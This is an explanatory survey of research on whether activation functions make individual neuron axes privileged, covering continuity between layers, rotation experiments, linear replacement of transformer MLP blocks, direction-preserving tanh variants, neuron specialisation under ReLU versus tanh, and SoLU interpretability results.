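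Tanh's error stays below 1 because its output doesn't vanish for large inputs of either sign, so the denominator never becomes tiny. The 300-fold gap between tanh and ReLU therefore exaggerates the difference in nonlinearity. When Jeong and colleagues fitted the best linear function to each activation on the network's own inputs, the relative residual was 0.46 for tanh and 0.50 for ReLU.

The large errors also vary a lot between runs. ReLU's error ranged from 131 to 232 over three random seeds, and the run that gave 214 gave 264 when repeated, while continuity hardly changed. The order of ReLU, GELU and SiLU in the table is therefore not evidence that SiLU breaks the symmetry most.

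### Nonlinear without special axes

Jeong and colleagues tested whether nonlinearity alone produces a shared frame by replacing the elementwise function with a rotation-equivariant one, which divides the whole pre-activation vector by its length. Continuity was 0.435 with this function and 0.911 with leaky ReLU of slope 0.1, although the two depart from linearity by similar amounts (0.33 and 0.30 on the paper's measure).

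They also tried fixed linear maps that don't commute with rotations. Scaling each coordinate by its own constant gave a continuity of 0.163, and permuting the coordinates gave 0.138, both lower than with no activation function. In these experiments, only functions that were nonlinear and didn't commute with rotations gave high continuity.

In the equivariant control, the gradients summed over training were already much less alike from layer to layer than in the leaky ReLU network (0.48 compared with 0.956). The loss of continuity between these gradients and the final weights was 0.045 in both networks. Layers drifting apart, the mechanism that Jeong and colleagues propose for linear networks, therefore does not explain the control's low score.

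### Drift in linear networks

In a linear network, changes to adjacent layers can cancel, as R and Rᵀ did earlier. Such changes don't affect the loss, so the gradient has no component along them. Adam can still move the weights in those directions because it rescales each weight's update separately.

Jeong and colleagues observed this in networks that started from very small weights. The linear network's continuity fell from 0.99 after one pass through the data to about 0.19 by the fifteenth, and its layers' leading directions turned by 83–90° over the same period. In the ReLU network, the leading directions turned by only 15–31°, mostly together, and continuity stayed near 0.95.

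An intervention supports the causal claim. Before each Adam step, the researchers removed the part of the update that lay along loss-preserving directions, which was 38% to 86% of the update's length. Continuity then stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the period in which it fell to 0.16 in an unmodified network. When they stopped the removal halfway through another run, continuity collapsed in that run too. Even with the removal, continuity declined to 0.53 by the fiftieth pass, and each condition had only one run. Results with ordinary gradient descent don't settle whether the drift is specific to Adam.

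### Rotating a trained network

The same study contains a more direct test of whether the nonlinearity marks out axes. Jeong and colleagues applied random rotations to the layers of finished networks, without retraining. In the linear network they could compensate exactly, and accuracy stayed at 91.5% however large the rotation. The ReLU network tolerated small rotations but not large ones:

| Largest angle of rotation | Linear network | ReLU network |
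|---|---|---|
| 0° | 91.5% | 97.6% |
| 29° | 91.5% | 96.3% |
| 57° | 91.5% | 50.2% |
| 115° | 91.5% | 10.3% |

Part of the damage in this test comes from the "hₗ +" term, which the rotation also disturbs. But applying unrestricted random rotations to only the weight matrices also reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. These rotations did not change the matrices' singular values, which measure how much the matrices stretch their inputs.

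This shows that the trained function depends on the axes. It doesn't measure the advantage of an aligned code, because training a network in a rotated code from the start could have produced weights that suited that code.

### A small transformer

Jeong and colleagues also trained transformers with 34 million parameters and eight gated MLP blocks, and varied the activation on the gate. They report perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

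| Activation on the gate | Continuity of the gate's input weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.820 | 42.8 |
| GELU | 0.804 | 41.9 |
| SiLU | 0.662 | 41.9 |
| none | 0.366 | 43.2 |

SiLU's lower score would fit weaker symmetry breaking, but the study has only one run per activation and does not report equivariance errors for these models. The effect is also specific to the gate, since removing SiLU raised continuity in the block's second input matrix from 0.225 to 0.359.

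A second experiment added a nonlinearity to the output of the value matrix in the attention layers, where transformers normally have none. With SiLU, continuity on the output side of that matrix rose from 0.04 to 0.47, and perplexity changed by less than the variation between runs. Large models have the same contrast without intervention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate scores 0.80 and the value matrix 0.13.

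### Replacing whole MLP blocks with linear maps

Removing the gate's activation raised perplexity by only 3%, but the gate's multiplication still provided nonlinearity. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) removed all nonlinearity from individual MLP blocks in six trained models that use GELU without gating. For each block, Balogh fitted the best linear map from inputs to outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, replaced the block with that map, and measured perplexity on other text.

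| Model | Parameters | Cheapest block to replace | Most expensive block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | +8.6% | +118% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | +1.9% | +513% |

The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out its first block, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. The figures for the three smaller Pythia models cover only five or six blocks per model. In GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-2.8B, replacing a middle block degrades performance much less than replacing one near either end.

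The nonlinearity matters much more for a few tokens than it does on average. In block 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in a token's loss was 0.003, but for 5% of tokens it was 0.45 or more. Balogh trained a simple classifier to choose between the linear map and the original block for each token. In GPT-2, it sent 25–56% of tokens through the linear map, which raised perplexity by less than 1%. Whether a word needed the nonlinearity depended on context, since most words that needed it in one set of articles didn't in another.

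Perplexity rose by 246% when Balogh replaced twelve middle blocks of GPT-2 Medium with linear ones at once. Replacing only blocks 10 to 13 raised it by 18%, and retraining the rest of the model then brought it 10.2% below the original. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear blocks had been harmful there, but the control experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. With extra training, the unmodified model improved by 14.8% and the version with four linear blocks by 13.5%. Only a version that could mix the linear and nonlinear paths improved more than the unmodified model, by 17.3%.

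### Can a replaceable layer have privileged axes?

It can, because the replacement is a linear map directly from the block's input to its output. It has no hidden neurons, so it doesn't show how the original block arranged its hidden layer.

A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 switches off on 2.3% of inputs, and a linear function of the pre-activation explains 99.5% of the variance of its output. Its pre-activation still falls on both sides of zero, which is the first condition in Yamins and Nayebi's matching theorem. If the network's output depends on the rare inputs that switch the neuron off, they can be enough to fix its axis.

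Ignoring that axis may nevertheless hurt performance only slightly, and Balogh's measurements give an upper bound on how much. Suppose someone rotates a block's hidden layer and can then choose new biases and output weights. With large enough positive biases, GELU passes everything through almost unchanged, so the output weights can reproduce any linear map of the block's input. A rotated code can therefore always do at least as well as the linear replacement. In block 8 of GPT-2 Medium, with the rest of the model fixed, the aligned code can be at most 1.6% better in perplexity than any rotated one. In the first block of Pythia-2.8B, the bound is too high to rule anything out. This argument ignores the extra activity that the biases cause.

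Individual neurons can still matter a lot to a model's performance. Kong and colleagues found the neurons whose pre-activations departed most from a normal distribution and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. Doing this to 2% of the gate neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 5% was enough in Qwen3 8B. Clamping randomly chosen neurons had much smaller effects. In Mistral, clamping the 1% of neurons with the least normal distributions did as much damage as clamping the 50% with the most normal ones.

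The negative side of smooth functions such as GELU carries information. In one Pythia neuron, the words "for" and "the" produced clearly different pre-activations, both negative. But Kong and colleagues compared neurons with other neurons, not with directions that mix several neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that this information is better stored along neuron axes than along diagonals.

A neuron that works as a switch is stronger evidence that its own axis is favoured, because its threshold applies only along that axis. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) describes neurons like this in the last block of GPT-2 Small. Seven neurons are on by default, and an eighth, the same two-level neuron that *Darkness Visible* examines, is usually on when they are off. The model's middle blocks have no comparable group.

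Other trained networks spread a variable over many neurons even though their layers favour the neuron axes. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) examines small transformers with gated layers, trained on tasks such as modular addition, and scores how strongly a response is concentrated on a single frequency. Individual neurons averaged 0.17 with both GELU and SiLU. The direction in which the activations varied most scored 0.49 with GELU and 0.48 with SiLU, so the clearest periodic signal was on a mixture of neurons.

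## Experiments that change the activation function

Researchers can isolate the effect of an activation function by training networks that differ only in that function. Some experiments measure where activation vectors cluster, others count the neurons whose responses have a recognisable meaning, and others follow what a single neuron learns.

### Moving the axes

Three papers by George Bird, all on small, fully connected networks, test the effect of the axes themselves. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* changes the directions along which tanh acts. Its networks are autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Bird chose a set of unit vectors b₁, b₂, …, spread as evenly as possible through the hidden space, and used the activation function

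f(x) = tanh(max(x·b₁, 0)) b₁ + tanh(max(x·b₂, 0)) b₂ + …

plus a correction for vectors that overlap. With twice as many vectors as neurons, this is ordinary tanh applied along a rotated set of axes.

To detect alignment, Bird rotated a probe direction through a full circle in the plane of two chosen vectors, counting the activation vectors near it at each angle, typically those within 26°. If activations gather around the chosen vectors, the count peaks whenever the probe passes one.

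In a network with 24 neurons and 48 chosen vectors, trained on handwritten digits, these peaks were absent before training and clear afterwards. They reached about 90% of the test images in some planes but were close to zero in many others, so the activations used only some of the available directions. In a network with 10 neurons and 20 chosen vectors, Bird repeated the sweep along the ordinary neuron axes and along random axes, and found no regular peaks in either case.

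The design rules out several other explanations. In the main experiment, Bird measured a layer before the first tanh, so tanh's limits of −1 and 1 couldn't have shaped the activations directly. Bird used no normalization and trained with momentum gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, treats all directions alike. Bird chose reconstruction over classification because a classifier's output has a special axis for each class.

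However, the activations didn't always gather on the chosen vectors. When there was one more vector than neurons, activations gathered in directions between the vectors in the smaller networks, but on the vectors in the larger ones. With four vectors per neuron, Bird found both patterns. The activation function determined which directions were special, but not whether training moved activations towards or away from them.

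### Removing the axes

Tanh can also act without any special directions. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared elementwise tanh with a function that applies tanh to the vector's length and leaves its direction alone:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖.

Elementwise tanh and the direction-preserving version give the same output for inputs that lie along a neuron axis, but different outputs elsewhere. For x = (2, 0.5), elementwise tanh gives (0.96, 0.46), which increases the vector's angle from the first axis from 14° to 26°. The direction-preserving version gives (0.94, 0.23), which keeps the angle at 14°.

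Bird trained five networks of each kind, which compressed small colour images from the CIFAR dataset to between 12 and 32 numbers. For each pair of neuron axes, Bird kept the activation vectors with at least 75% of their length in the plane of that pair, then overlaid all the planes in one plot.

With elementwise tanh, training concentrated the activations into narrow beams, some along the neuron axes and some along diagonals. With the direction-preserving function, the activations usually formed smooth rings or broad patches. The deeper networks with this function formed clusters, but not consistently along the axes. In the main comparison, the measured layer again came before any activation function, so the difference must have arisen through training.

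For the 18-neuron networks, the number of points in the plots grew from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training with elementwise tanh, and stayed near 2,000 with the other function. Bird takes this as a sign that the great majority of activations were aligned. But a vector close to one axis counts once in each of the 17 planes that contain the axis, so the 200,000 points could come from about 12,000 images, less than a quarter of the dataset.

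The evidence for clustering is visual, with no statistic to measure it, and the plots have known distortions. Because many planes share each axis, a chance clump near an axis appears repeatedly, and Bird produced faint clusters this way from random data. The plots also miss activations spread over many neurons. A vector spread evenly over 18 neurons has only a third of its length in any one plane, so it never appears. In some 12-neuron networks, elementwise tanh left fewer activations near the axes than the direction-preserving function did.

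Bird also compared the two activation functions on reconstruction error. When the images were standardised pixel by pixel, the direction-preserving tanh had the lower error in every CIFAR architecture. With raw pixel values, the results were mixed. Because the experiment varied the activation function, it doesn't show whether an aligned code gives lower error than a rotated one.

Jeong and colleagues provide some independent support. Their rotation-equivariant control also lacked the shared structure that appeared with leaky ReLU, although they measured agreement between layers instead of clustering.

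Bird attributes the effect to the gradient. An elementwise function multiplies each component of the gradient by its own slope at that neuron. At pre-activations of (2, 0.5), tanh has slopes of 0.07 and 0.79, so a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.07, 0.79) and almost all the change goes to the second neuron. The direction-preserving function doesn't depend on the neuron axes in this way. This difference explains how the axes affect training, but it doesn't predict whether activations will align with the axes or with diagonals.

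### Rewriting a layer that has no axes

Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses the freedom to rotate such layers to simplify trained networks. Any weight matrix W between two hidden layers can be written as

W = RΛQᵀ,

where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. If both layers use direction-preserving activation functions, R and Qᵀ can pass through them and merge with the neighbouring weight matrices. Only Λ remains between the layers, so each neuron connects to a single neuron in the next layer.

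Bird tested this on image classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Rewriting the connection between these layers changed the outputs by less than 0.001%, which is consistent with rounding error. By contrast, random rotations reduced the accuracy of Jeong and colleagues' ReLU network to chance.

The rewriting also shows which neurons are least important, because a small entry in Λ means a weak connection. Removing the 50 neurons with the smallest entries changed the outputs by 3–4% without retraining, while removing 75 changed them by about 60%. These tests confirm that rotating such a layer doesn't change what the network computes, so there is no more point in asking whether a feature lies on one of its neuron axes than there is in a linear layer.

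### Leaky ReLU and the diagonal

In the 2025 study, Bird repeated the autoencoder comparison using leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01. In the first hidden layer, the activations formed two narrow beams pointing in opposite directions along a single diagonal and seldom lay along the neuron axes. A version of leaky ReLU that depends only on the vector's length again gave smoother distributions.

An elementwise function can produce sharp clusters whose position depends on the axes and still favour a rotated code. Bird's explanation is that leaky ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only if all its coordinates are positive, which is just one of the 262,144 possible sign combinations for 18 neurons. Bird suggests that training arranges the activations to cross the boundary of this all-positive region.

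Another possible reason is that leaky ReLU multiplies all of a vector's coordinates by the same number when they have the same sign, which preserves the vector's direction. An autoencoder needs to preserve information, so it may benefit from keeping activations in the regions where the coordinates are all positive or all negative. This would resemble how toy networks use positive biases to avoid ReLU's nonlinearity.

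Bird then built two variants of leaky ReLU that treat positive and negative values alike, as tanh does. Both shrink small values strongly and large ones less. The first acts on each coordinate separately, while the second multiplies the whole vector by a single factor that depends on the largest absolute value among the coordinates. Beams appeared along the neuron axes with both variants, more often with the second.

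The second variant never changes a vector's direction and isn't elementwise. It still distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions because it depends on the vector's largest coordinate, which differs between (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) even though they have the same length. An activation function can therefore favour the neuron axes without acting on each coordinate separately.

### How a ReLU neuron specialises

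*Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) extends the gradient argument by following the weights of individual neurons. In the basic task, inputs come from four random clusters, and the network must answer yes for A₁ and A₂ and no for B₁ and B₂. The network has one hidden layer, and its output weights are fixed at 1 or −1, so only the input weights w change. The results were similar when the output weights could also change.

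Each input xᵢ changes the weights of a neuron by an amount proportional to

εᵢ σ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where εᵢ is the network's error on that input multiplied by the neuron's output weight. For a neuron with output weight 1, ε is positive for the A clusters and negative for the B clusters. The slope σ′ determines how much the neuron learns from each input.

In a simple example, each cluster is replaced by its centre, and the four centres are perpendicular unit vectors. The errors are equally large, and the neuron's initial pre-activation is 0.5 for A₁ and −0.5 for the other three.

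With ReLU, the slope is 1 for A₁ and 0 for the others, so the neuron learns only from A₁. Its pre-activation for A₁ rises from 0.5 to 1, then 2 and beyond, while its pre-activations for the other three stay at −0.5. The neuron therefore still outputs 0 for A₂, even though A₁ and A₂ require the same answer.

With tanh, the slope starts at 0.79 for all four clusters. The pre-activation rises for both A clusters and falls for both B clusters. As the response to A₁ approaches tanh's upper limit, the slope there drops, and the pre-activation for A₂ catches up. By the time the pre-activation for A₁ reaches 2, the one for A₂ has risen from −0.5 to 1.92. The neuron now represents the answer and barely distinguishes the two A clusters.

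In the trained networks, almost all tanh neurons came to represent the answer. Some ReLU neurons did too, while others favoured one cluster, depending on their initial weights. Both functions are elementwise, so the existence of privileged axes can't explain the difference.

Alleman and colleagues considered two possible causes of the difference between ReLU and tanh networks. Unlike ReLU, tanh levels off on both sides and is nearly linear around zero. To separate these properties, they trained networks with a ReLU clipped at 1, which levels off on both sides but still has a corner at zero. These networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting an ordinary ReLU sideways, so that it was linear around zero, made only a modest difference. Levelling off on only one side is therefore the main cause of specialisation in these tasks.

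In the example, which uses only the cluster centres, a neuron that starts out inactive at the centre of A₂ would never learn from it, because the clipped ReLU's slope there is zero. In the experiments, inputs were scattered around each centre, so a few from A₂ could still activate the neuron. Clipping stops the response to A₁ from growing, which gives the response to A₂ time to catch up.

The result also depends on the task. When the clusters sat at the corners of a square, with one class on each diagonal, even tanh neurons specialised in single clusters. No straight line separates the classes in that arrangement, so a single neuron can't represent the answer directly. Adding noise to the training inputs also made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

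Alleman and colleagues found similar differences between ReLU and tanh in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and in image classifiers. In these networks, they mainly compared distances and angles between activation vectors, or tested whether a linear classifier could recover a label. Rotating the activation vectors would not change these results, so the direct evidence that individual neurons specialise comes from the weights in the small networks.

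### The same rule with GELU and SiLU

GELU and SiLU also level off only for negative inputs, but their slopes don't drop to zero when the input reaches zero. The calculation with four perpendicular centres, extended here to functions not in the paper, shows why the scale of the initial pre-activations matters.

If a GELU neuron's pre-activation for A₂ starts at −0.5, the slope there is positive, so the neuron learns from A₂ and can come to respond to both A clusters. The slope changes sign at GELU's minimum, near −0.75. If the pre-activation starts below that point, training pushes it further down, and the neuron specialises in A₁. For SiLU, the slope changes sign near −1.28.

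Suppose the initial pre-activations are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The following table gives the probability that a neuron with a positive output weight will fail to learn from a particular A cluster:

| Function | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GELU | 0.6% | 7% | 23% | 35% |
| SiLU | below 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | 26% |
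| tanh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GELU and SiLU neurons start by learning from nearly every input, as tanh neurons do, when their initial pre-activations are small. If those pre-activations are large, the neurons learn almost nothing from many inputs from the start, as ReLU neurons do. The numbers apply only to this simplified task, because in a real network clusters overlap, errors change during training, and inputs scatter around the cluster centres.

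### Specialised neurons can still form a rotated code

A neuron can be monosemantic even if the variable it represents doesn't lie along its axis. Suppose two tanh neurons both learn the yes/no answer, one with output weight 1 and the other with −1. Their activations are close to (1, −1) for every A input and (−1, 1) for every B input. These activations cluster on a diagonal, so Bird's plots would show a rotated code, even though each neuron has one clear meaning when examined separately.

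If two ReLU neurons instead specialise in A₁ and A₂, the activations for those clusters lie near (1, 0) and (0, 1), so specialisation does coincide with clustering on the axes. The tanh result therefore doesn't conflict with Bird's finding of beams along the axes. Alleman and colleagues' basic task needs only one yes/no answer, which many neurons can share, whereas an autoencoder has to preserve many properties of an image with few neurons.

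Clusters on an axis also may not have an obvious meaning. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* searches hand-picked planes of several networks for meanings. In one CIFAR network, ships and aeroplanes gave strongly negative values along one of tanh's special directions, while frogs, horses and trucks gave positive ones. Bird interprets this as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. In a network trained on digits, one direction responded most to 1, 7, 3 and 2, a grouping that is harder to interpret. Some other directions showed no clear difference between categories, and Bird calls the results preliminary.

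### Nameable units with and without a ReLU

Godfrey and colleagues used an automated naming test on much larger networks. Bau and others had developed the test for image classifiers, using pictures in which people had labelled objects, textures, colours and scenes pixel by pixel. It compares the regions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% with the regions people gave a particular label. The unit counts as a detector for that label if the overlap exceeds 4% of the area the two sets of regions cover together.

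Godfrey and colleagues also applied the test to directions that mix several neurons. They gradually applied a random rotation, starting from the neuron axes, to see whether the number of nameable units changed. Bau and others had already found that rotation reduced the number in AlexNet, an older network.

The new comparison used ResNet-50, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs. Each of its blocks adds its output to a running vector and then applies ReLU to the sum. This gives the vector a privileged basis, which a transformer's residual stream lacks. Godfrey and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 without this ReLU but kept the nonlinearities inside the blocks. It still classified 76.1% of test images correctly. They also tested ConvNeXt, a newer design with no activation function at this point.

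In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of nameable units fell as the rotation moved away from the neuron axes. In the modified version, it stayed about the same, and in ConvNeXt it rose. Since the modified network learned the same task from the same data, this is good evidence that the ReLU made individual neurons more nameable than mixtures of them. The difference between the two ResNets can't be due to the Adam optimizer, because Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified one using gradient descent with momentum.

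The size of the effect is harder to interpret because both networks without the ReLU had far fewer nameable units at every rotation, which left less room for the number to fall. Removing the ReLU therefore removed the advantage of the neuron axes and also made mixed directions less nameable. Inside the residual blocks, the share of nameable units tended to rise with rotation, contrary to what Godfrey and colleagues expected.

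The result shows that people can name more of what individual neurons detect when a ReLU acts on them, but the test doesn't measure whether each feature has its own neuron. A unit can pass because its strongest responses overlap with pictures of dogs, even if many other units also respond to dogs. It can also fail because the dataset has no label for what it represents.

### An activation function that shrinks spread-out vectors

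Elhage and colleagues tried to strengthen the preference for neuron axes in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced GELU in transformer language models with a function called SoLU, which multiplies each pre-activation by a weight:

SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ · e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

The weights add up to 1, so a larger weight for one neuron leaves less for the others. If one pre-activation is much larger than the rest, its weight is close to 1 and SoLU leaves it almost unchanged. If several are equally large, each gets only a fraction of the weight, so they all shrink. Each neuron's output depends on the whole layer, so SoLU is not elementwise.

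To compare the models, human raters looked at the passages of text that activated a neuron most strongly and judged whether the passages had something in common, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The raters found a readily apparent meaning in 35% of neurons with the ordinary activation function and 60% with SoLU.

SoLU alone made the models perform worse. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization after it, which subtracts the average activation and rescales the result to a standard size. But this step can undo much of the shrinking, as two vectors of equal length show:

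| Pre-activations | After SoLU | Length after SoLU | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | (0.98, 0.98, −0.02, −0.02) | 1.39 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

SoLU shrinks the spread-out vector by almost two thirds and the concentrated one by only 5%. After normalization, both have length 2. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore pass through the layer with small activations and still strongly affect the next layer, as long as no other neuron is much more active at the same time.

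Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU probably makes some features easier to see by hiding others in small activations. The raters couldn't detect these hidden features because they saw only the text that activated each neuron most strongly. Godfrey and colleagues' naming test would also miss such features, since it discards all but the top 0.5% of a unit's activations.
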